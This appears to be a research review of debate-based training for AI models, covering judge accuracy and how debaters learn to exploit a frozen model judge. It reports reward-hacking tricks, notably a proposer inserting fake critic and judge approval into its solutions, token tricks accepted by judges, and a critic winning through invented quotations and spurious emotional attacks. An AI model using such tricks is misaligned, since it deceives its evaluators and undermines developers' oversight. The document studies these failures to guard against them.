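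Training the judge raised accuracy in Anthropic's experiment, but training the debaters did not. Arnesen and colleagues did raise accuracy by training the debaters, and a developer would want both gains. The number of speeches probably doesn't explain the different results, because Arnesen and colleagues' judge was equally accurate on debates with one turn and with two.

The judge was also much less reliable on hard questions. It was right on 82.5% of the questions that the debating model could answer by itself, but on only 65.7% of those the model got wrong, which are the ones it has the most to learn from.

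### Whether the judge still works on new questions

Anthropic planned to test whether a trained judge would generalise to a new task. The researchers would first train debaters and a judge together on several tasks with known answers. They would then freeze the judge and keep training the debaters, probably starting from a separate model, on a task the judge had never seen. If the plan worked, the judge would give reliable answers on the new task once the debaters had learned to argue well. The researchers would use the known answers for that task only to check the result. They needed more tasks before they could try this, and considered the shortage their main obstacle.

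Freezing the judge on a new task also partly answers an objection from 2018. Irving and colleagues trained their digit classifier in advance because they thought training judge and debaters together would be "particularly bad as a test of debate". Joint training assumes that someone knows the truth during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does. The objection applies only partly to Anthropic's 77.7% result, because the judge had been trained on questions of exactly the same type but never saw the answers to the validation questions.

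It's hard to predict how well such a judge would generalise. Some of the skills it learns should be useful in any debate, such as noticing that a debater has ignored an objection, but others are specific to the task. For example, counting verified quotations from a story won't help it judge a debate about a proof, which has no such quotations.

*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to manage discussions in which several models cooperate on a question. The moderator was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, yet it also improved accuracy on competition mathematics and on a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter moderator could manage 8-billion-parameter debaters, and on several benchmarks it did better than a judge that was only prompted. However, the models in these discussions were not trying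 to win, so the moderator was never tested against models that had learned to persuade it.

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether a small model trained on known answers can teach a larger one. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each candidate answer for three turns. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen-7B on half of the data, including the debate transcripts, to mark answers correct or incorrect. Qwen-7B then labelled the other half, and Qwen-14B trained on those labels without seeing the answer key.

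They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B trained without debates was 90.0% accurate, and Qwen-14B trained on correct answers was 93.4% accurate. Qwen-14B trained on the smaller model's labels reached 92.6% with debates and 91.5% without them, recovering 76% and 44% of the gap between the first two scores. Debates also raised the share of the gap recovered on two reading datasets, from 51% to 69% and from 30% to 57%.

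On a fourth dataset, which records people's preferences between chatbot replies, the share of the gap that the student recovered rose from 35% to 70%. That result deserves little weight because the gap was very small. The ceiling was 50.8%, about what random guessing would score on a balanced task with two options.

Most of the improvement came from averaging four small models that had each read a different debate on the same question. One small model reading one debate raised the student's accuracy on SciQ only from 91.5% to 91.7%, and four models that all read the same debate raised it to 91.8%. Averaging across debates is hard to use in debate training, because the algorithm learns from differences between debates on one question. A developer could average verdicts over several debates about the same proposed answer, but averaging over debates about different answers would erase the differences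 the debaters need to learn from.

Small models also struggle with long transcripts. Lang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when debates ran beyond three turns, which they attribute to the debaters' difficulty with long contexts. In an earlier design, from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), the small model reads only the explanations from the final round.

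In the experiments of Lang and colleagues, the labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same datasets, and no debater received a reward for convincing the small model. The results therefore support training a judge on known answers within one subject, but they don't show whether the judge would work on another subject or stay accurate when debaters learn to exploit it.

### Prompting an existing model

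A prompted judge is much quicker to set up. The developer writes instructions on what the judge will read, what counts as a win and how to state the verdict. The model and instructions then stay fixed for the whole run, which keeps the reward consistent but means the judge can't correct an error once the debaters have found it.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge because GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and too ready to agree with a lone consultant. These faults may matter less in a debate. When the researchers showed the trained debaters' arguments to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those under the fine-tuned judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one judge. However, these correlations compare overall win rates, and two judges can rank the debaters similarly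 while disagreeing about many individual debates.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also directly compares training a judge with relying on a frozen one. The researchers used known correct answers to train the critic's model in two ways on a fixed set of proposed solutions to mathematics problems. The model learned to classify the solutions accurately when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing a frozen, prompted judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A developer with known answers in a subject may therefore gain more by training a judge on them than by training a critic to persuade an existing judge.

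### How accurate a prompted judge has to be

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that it passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes, which is its rate of false acceptance. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, then

average reward for a correct answer − average reward for a wrong answer = *t* − *f*

This difference is 1 with an answer key and 0.5 with a judge that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Training with that judge still pushes the proposer towards correct answers, but half as strongly, while the noise in the rewards stays about the same if half of the answers are correct. Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of debates, so the developer needs about four times as many debates to get an equally clear signal. If *t* equals *f*, the verdicts carry no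 information about correctness, and if *t* is below *f*, they push the proposer towards wrong answers.

This calculation assumes the judge errs at random. If the judge tends to accept wrong answers written in a confident tone, the proposer can get more reward by sounding confident, and extra debates will only make it learn this faster.

The judge also has to tell apart different answers to the same question, because the algorithm compares those answers. A judge that passed every answer to an easy question and failed every answer to a hard one would look accurate on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, since most answers to the easy ones are correct and most answers to the hard ones are wrong. But all eight debates on any one question would get the same reward, so the debaters would learn nothing. A developer checking a prompted judge should therefore test it on several answers to each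 question.

A weak judge can train a model to become more accurate than the judge itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model that played both debaters started slightly below the judge's accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% when it trained through debate and at 72.6% when the same judge assessed its answers without a critic. It reached 77.3% when it trained on the answer key.

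The paper points out that judging in that experiment was harder than it might seem. The verdict depends on whether the final answer is correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. A judge that accepts the critic's objection to one step may then have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right. Assessing only the disputed step would be easier, but the verdict would then be about that step rather than the final answer.

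### When a critic makes the verdict more accurate

A critic helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes the test cases, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

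The proposer wrote an answer and argued for it, and the critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the answer and all the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the consultant defended an answer it chose itself, which is a fairer comparison than forcing it to defend a wrong answer half the time.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the answers that deserve the verdict receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Judges who approve of everything score poorly on this measure. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who passes them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it catches no wrong answers.

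| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the claims: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
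| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge did better than before when it had no critic. The researchers treat the lower figure as more reliable, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. A change of wording can roughly halve the effect, which is a risk for anyone who plans to keep one prompt for a whole training run.

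The judge's own ability does not explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its problems and gained almost nothing. Having a debater that finds checking easier than solving isn't enough either, since this was true in all five pairs.

Two other conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working alone. The judge also checked claims less often when it had a critic, with the rate falling from 82% to 31% among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

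The two conditions failed together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either one alone would be enough. Both plausibly matter, because even a careful judge can't gain much from a critic that has no information the judge lacks, and a careless judge may ignore good criticism or accept bad criticism. But the researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

In the successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. False acceptance was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while false rejection hardly changed. In the earlier example, lowering *f* from 0.3 to 0.2 raises *t* − *f* from 0.5 to 0.6, which cuts the debates needed from about four times to a little under three times the number required with an answer key.

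When the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the question, training discourages correct answers that the judge fails, because their rewards fall below average. This weakens Elasky and colleagues' argument that false acceptance is the worse error in training because it teaches bad reasoning, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward from good reasoning. Raising *f* by ten points shrinks *t* − *f* exactly as much as lowering *t* by ten points. There is still good reason to worry more about false acceptance, because a proposer can search for wrong answers that the judge will pass.

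Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the judge saw only the openings, its verdicts matched those from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. A developer labelling answers can probably save money by asking for one critique and skipping the rebuttals. The study did not train any models, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

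Applying these results to training poses a more serious difficulty. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge was mostly adopting the critic's verdict. This works when the critic gives its actual assessment, but a critic trained to win has little incentive to agree, even with a correct answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

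Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate to assign rewards. To do this, the developer needs a set of problems with known answers. The developer can then compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's on those problems and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks claims. Because training changes the critic, it seems wise to repeat these checks during the run.

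### A weaker judge or the most capable one

Researchers disagree about whether the judge should be weaker than the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* deliberately uses a weaker one. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next. A weaker judge is also the closest available stand-in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are.

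A weak judge also leaves something for debate to improve. The paper contrasts its approach with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose debaters could already solve and judge most of the easier mathematics problems in their dataset. It suggests that this is why they limited the debaters' hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In a small debate run on competition problems with the same 30-billion-parameter model as debater and judge, the judge was nearly perfect from the start. Training with debate, consultancy and the answer key gave similar results, but a run with such an accurate judge provides very little evidence about whether debate helps.

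Other researchers who train debaters now expect developers to use their most capable model as the judge. If new models are at least as well aligned as old ones, that weakens a common reason for preferring an older judge, which is that it seems safer to trust. A stronger judge should also make fewer mistakes for the debaters to exploit. On this view, developers would fine-tune the judge on small, simple claims that people can assess, until it assesses them at least as well as people do. The accuracy of its verdicts on harder claims would depend on how well that training generalises.

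A frontier judge may be the better choice even if a critic doesn't improve its verdicts. In the five pairs, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at classifying answers, and that advantage may disappear if the same model plays both roles. But a developer who wants to train a good model cares about how accurate the verdicts are, not how much the debate contributes, and a frontier judge that gains nothing from a critic may still be more accurate than a weak judge that gains 15 points. In that case the developer could drop the critic and save the cost of the debate, at least until the judge starts making errors that a critic would catch.

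A frontier judge is harder to justify if its alignment is in doubt, since people can't easily check it. If it is a copy of the debaters, it probably also shares their blind spots. A weaker judge from the same family doesn't fully avoid this problem. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so the gap between them may not resemble the gap between a person and a much more capable AI system.

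A weaker judge is the better choice for research on whether people could supervise stronger systems, because success with a judge as capable as the debaters wouldn't answer that question. Developers training a model that people will use have good reason to choose the most accurate judge they can afford, provided they have evidence of its reliability besides its own verdicts. Known answers can supply that evidence in subjects that have them, but in other subjects it has to come from people.

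## How debaters learn to exploit a fixed model judge

Judge exploitation, which some researchers call judge hacking or reward hacking, means that debaters learn to win through the judge's errors rather than through better answers or arguments. A frozen judge may do well on every debate that its developers test and still do badly after a few hundred updates to the debaters, because the debates it judges have changed.

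### Telling exploitation apart from other changes

A rising reward is not enough to reveal exploitation. Let *a* be the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. As before, *t* and *f* are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge passes. Then

average reward = *a t* + (1 − *a*) *f*

Suppose 60% of a proposer's answers are correct, and the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.60. If the proposer gets better at the problems and answers 80% correctly, the reward rises to 0.70. If it instead finds a way of writing that gets 55% of its wrong answers past the judge, the reward also rises to 0.70. A developer can tell these cases apart only with known answers or human verdicts.

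In the first case, the proposer is stronger and the judge's error rates stay the same. Honest persuasion changes the error rates by making the verdicts more accurate. A proposer that explains a correct solution more clearly raises *t*, and a critic that points to a real mistake lowers *f*. Some habits, such as a confident tone, can raise both *t* and *f*, so it matters whether the gap between them grows or shrinks.

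Debaters can exploit only the judge errors they can cause. If a judge marks one in five correct answers wrong at random, whatever the debaters write, the reward is noisier but the debaters have nothing to exploit.

Many judges lean towards one kind of error before debater training begins. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, with debaters that had not been trained to win. A developer who finds mostly false acceptances halfway through a run should therefore compare them with the judge's errors at the start before concluding that the debaters caused them.

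### How an error spreads

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits is an early case of exploitation, although its debaters did not learn. Irving and colleagues chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. Before every move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and had the fixed judge score the results, so it could search directly for the judge's weak points.

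The judge's errors on random pixels were scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Debate removed most of the judge's errors, and the remaining ones were mostly errors a liar could cause on purpose.

The liar did better when it could adapt instead of having to commit to a false digit in advance. The honest player then won 74.4% of the games, down from 88.9%. The order of play also mattered more in that version, where the honest player won 81.5% of the games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

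Trained debaters find the judge's weak points more slowly, because a trick has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it. After that, its growth compounds. Suppose a trick appears in one debate in 1,000, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.2. With 512 debates per step, it appears about once every two steps at first, and a person reading a small sample would probably miss it. After 38 steps it appears in half of the debates, and after about 63 it appears in 99%. Real training is less regular, but a rare trick can still spread to most debates well within a run of 100 steps.

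Debaters most easily learn to exploit judge errors that recur across questions. A judge's misunderstanding of one geometry problem helps them only when that problem comes up, while a bias toward confident language can help them on every problem.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some evidence that debaters learn exploits that work across questions. Models trained on the answer key earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, while models trained on a judge's verdicts had a smaller gap. This difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary little from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, debaters could learn a trick from a few questions and use it on all the others. A small gap is therefore not reassuring, since the same tricks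 may be earning the reward on new questions.

How soon a trick spreads depends on how often the model tries it and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) calls the product of these two rates the trick's exposure. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and is accepted 95% of the time earns less than one, so the first trick should spread sooner even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

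They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with no opponent, against seven judges. The tricks included answering with a single curly bracket or with the words "Thought process:". In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge accepted that trick more often than any other in only six of those runs.

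Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Their results therefore show which of several available tricks will win, but not how often a model would find one on its own. A debate also has a critic who might expose the trick.

When choosing a judge, high accuracy on an ordinary test doesn't guarantee that the judge will be hard to exploit. One judge scored 97.9% on such a test and another scored 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with particular tricks, which ordinary answers hardly ever contain.

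Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where most answers fail. The algorithm in these runs compares eight answers to a question and divides each difference from the average reward by the spread of the rewards. If a share *q* of the answers passes, each one that passes counts for

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

This is 2.47 when one of eight answers passes and 0.54 when six pass. Training therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when it works on questions where honest attempts usually fail. This is a problem for debate, which is meant to supervise answers to hard questions.

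### What happens to the true reward

The standard description of this process comes from work on reward models, which predict human preferences. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score highly on one of the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

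The researchers tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. This number is zero if the model still gives every response its original probability, and it grows as the probabilities change. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The *α* term is the benefit of further optimisation, and the *β* term is a loss that eventually grows faster. The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5 and returns to zero when *d* is about 12.2. Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted their data, and they note that it probably fails when *d* is close to zero.

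Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A debate judge usually starts as a much more capable model, so this threshold may not apply to it, but it is a reason to be careful with judges fitted to only a few hundred human verdicts. Increasing the language model being trained from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not widen the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so a stronger learner did not exploit the proxy more in that experiment.

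Gao and colleagues also show why random error alone cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances. Then each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, or noise that breaks these assumptions.

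*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Debaters can begin exploiting the judge before that stage, while their answers are still improving.

Debate also makes the reward curve harder to read. Because the two sides' rewards add up to one, their average is always 0.5, even if both sides win through the judge's errors. A developer therefore has to measure the verdicts directly.

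### Measuring the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, in this case whether the answer is correct and whether the judge passed it. Let *TP* be the number of correct answers that the judge passes and *TN* the number of wrong answers that it fails. *FP* counts false acceptances and *FN* counts false rejections. Then

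MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1. The table shows three invented sets of 100 debates, each with 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

| | *TP* | *FN* | *FP* | *TN* | Proposer's average reward | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
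|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploitation | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 0.60 | 76% | 0.50 |
| The proposer exploits the judge | 57 | 3 | 32 | 8 | 0.89 | 65% | 0.23 |
| The critic exploits the judge | 24 | 36 | 4 | 36 | 0.28 | 60% | 0.33 |

For the first row, the calculation is (48 × 28 − 12 × 12) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.50.

The MCC falls in both kinds of exploitation, although the proposer's reward rises in one and falls in the other. The share of right verdicts can mislead. It is lowest when the critic exploits the judge, but the judge still separates correct answers from wrong ones better then than when the proposer exploits it. The difference *t* − *f* is 0.30 in the last row and only 0.15 in the row above. A judge that passed everything would also be right 60% of the time, but its MCC would by convention be 0.

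The MCC can also fall without exploitation. If *t* stays at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, the MCC is 0.61 when half of the answers are correct and 0.49 when 90% are. As a proposer improves, it may also stop making obvious mistakes, leaving only subtle ones that the judge is more likely to miss. To establish exploitation, researchers also need to read transcripts and check whether accuracy is falling.

### Training with and without a critic

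*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) is the clearest test of whether a critic protects the judge. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout training.

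In the debate runs, one model played both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Each side's reward was its share of the votes. In the single-player runs, the judge voted on the solution without a critic's reply. Another run used RLVR, with rewards based on the answer key. In the judged runs, the researchers used the known answers only to measure results, and they kept half the problems for validation.

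| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single player | 3 | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Proposer and critic | 4 | 74.7% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

The single player's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, just as the proxy score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Debate's peak accuracy was about two points higher, which recovers 45% of the gap between the single player and the answer key. The researchers consider debate's stable accuracy more important than its higher peak. On a task without known answers, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

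Debate's higher peak is the less certain result. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate beats the single player, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together. It also pools four debate runs that differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, and relies on only one answer-key run to set the upper end of the gap. The researchers also located each run's peak on the same validation problems they used to report its height, which tends to make every peak look slightly too high.

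Ordinary changes in the MCC probably can't explain the single player's decline. With the error rates from the earlier example, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower the MCC by only about 0.02, and the single player's accuracy eventually fell instead.

The pace of training is a more serious complication. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the single player's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had received less training at any given step. Slower training might delay exploitation, but it does not explain why debate reached a higher peak. The researchers also played earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other and found little sign of improvement after about 40% of the run, yet accuracy still held after that point.

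### What the single player learned to write

The single player's most common trick was to impersonate the critic or the judge, adding comments to its solution in their voice that approved of its work. The trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The set-up may have made this trick easier to find, because the proposer was prompted to expect an opponent called Bob, who never spoke in the single-player runs. The model also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes said the problem was flawed.

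One published transcript is about a secretary's in-tray. During the day, the boss puts nine numbered letters on the pile in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, we learn only that letter 8 is finished. The problem is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed.

The model counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places for letter 9 in the order, plus the case in which it is already finished. Adding up *k* + 2 over all 128 sets of remaining letters gives 704.

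The solution also included claims that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge had found the logic good, along with a prediction of an "easy win". The real judge restated the argument and passed it. Its summary put letter 9 at the end of the order, although the solution had put it at the start, and the judge missed the contradiction.

The judge's responses shrank over the same runs, from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. Its weights were frozen, so the change must have come from its inputs. A solution that already contains a favourable assessment may lead a language model to write another one. Part of the exploitation may therefore have been getting the judge to check less thoroughly.

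Debate did not produce the same impersonation. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the judge kept working through the solution step by step. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble about wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

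The researchers don't know exactly why debate kept the judge accurate. They suspect that the model kept learning mathematics for longer because persuasion brought less reward. In their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they report that the single player learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, to find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

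*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows how badly training can go without a critic, using much smaller models. One judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, but the models' most likely answers were not detectably more accurate. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 9% with one of the weaker judges and to 2% with another.

### When the critic exploits the judge

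The critic can exploit the judge too. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which proposals became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the Qwen model itself in another.

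Debate took two forms. In the shorter one, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The longer one added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final speech from the critic. The comparison conditions were consultancy, in which the judge read only the proposal, and training on the answer key.

Accuracy on new problems rose in every condition. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate scored between consultancy and the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the conditions were hard to tell apart.

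In the longer debates with the Llama judge, however, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in severe, emotional language, usually by insisting that it was incomplete or not a proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its opening speech and then attack the proposal in its last one, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also rejected more and more correct proposals, but the change was slower and less extreme.

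In the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, judges mostly erred by accepting too much. Here the judge's errors shifted in the direction that rewarded the critic, which is harder to mistake for ordinary error than a rise in false acceptance would be. The transcripts show how this shift happened.

The accuracy results are weaker evidence. They come from a single random seed, and more work went into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The researchers present the runs as an illustration and don't claim to show that one method beats another.

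### How a proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. The algorithm compares answers to the same question, so if the critic's harsh language lowers every answer's chance of passing, the average falls too and much of the effect cancels out.

Suppose half of the answers are correct. At first the judge passes 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to exploit it, the judge passes only 15% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The share of right verdicts falls from 75% to 57%, and the MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The proposer wins less often, but when it does win, its answer is correct 88% of the time, up from 73%.

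Learning becomes less efficient. If a question has eight debates and the proposer's answer is correct in four of them, there is a 48% chance that the judge sides with the critic in all eight. If each debate gets a single vote, the proposer learns nothing from that question. Averaging several votes per debate helps, because a correct answer might still win two votes out of eight while a wrong one wins none.

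Exploitation by the proposer does not cancel out in this way, so it can reverse the proposer's reward signal rather than just weaken it, as a critic's exploitation does. If a wrong answer with a trick passes 90% of the time and an honest correct answer passes 80%, the comparison favours the wrong answer, and training makes it more common.

If the critic's rhetoric works equally well against correct and wrong answers, *t* equals *f* and the proposer learns nothing about correctness from the verdicts. It might instead learn to write solutions that withstand the critic's attacks, whether or not they are correct. When the Google DeepMind team did preliminary runs without limiting the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge and accuracy collapsed.

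Part of a rise in accuracy can also come from greater consistency. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes misses an answer it would usually get right. Training can make it choose its most likely answer more often. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, two models' accuracy with ordinary random sampling rose by 13 and 23 percentage points after 50 training steps. When the models always chose the most likely word, the gains were only 0.4 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody has shown that greater consistency raised accuracy in the Qwen debates, but measuring accuracy both ways would help to rule it out.

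How much a dishonest critic matters also depends on which outputs developers plan to use. The Google DeepMind team would use only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the critic. They accept a critic that lies if the pressure makes the proposer more accurate, much as a defence lawyer argues a client's case regardless of guilt. They were still unhappy with the critic's capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws, which they regard as exploiting the judge.

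### Why the two teams' results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task, since the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems. Their own model had more to learn in both roles. They also used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all the model's weights.

The team behind the Qwen runs blames the rules of its game. The critic never gained anything by admitting that a proposal was correct, and it always had the last word. The digit experiment somewhat supports the point about speaking last, since the liar did much better when it moved second.

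But the Google DeepMind debates also had both features. The critic received whatever share of the reward the proposer lost, and it spoke last. These rules may encourage exploitation, but they can't explain why only one of the two judges held up.

Google DeepMind's limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique is a more likely reason. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic quickly came to win almost every debate by writing at length. The Qwen critics could write several hundred words in each speech.

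The judge's ability probably also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted its claims. The weaker judge also deteriorated faster in the Qwen runs.

Neither difference explains why accuracy rose in the Qwen runs but collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit. The Qwen proposer could already solve most of the problems, so to improve, it may have needed only to learn to fit its reasoning into its 768-token limit. Even a poor judge might reward that. Training the Qwen debaters on problems they can't yet solve, with the same judges and rules, would test this explanation.

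There is still little published evidence on debate training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, cites only these two projects and the 2024 run by Arnesen and colleagues as work that trains models through debate. It calls preventing judge exploitation an open challenge and adds that advanced systems may also learn to exploit human biases.

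## Measures against exploitation and what they cost

Developers can make a judge harder to exploit by changing what it reads, what the debaters may write, or how its verdicts become rewards. They can also use a better judge. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and some of it is from preliminary runs that the paper describes in a sentence or two.

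### What the judge reads

The judge in that project read the question, the proposer's solution and the critique. It had no answer key, calculator or search engine. Each debater reasoned privately, with no length limit, and then wrote a response, and the judge and the opponent saw only the response, not the reasoning. A debater that failed to mark off its private reasoning correctly received −1 instead of its usual reward.

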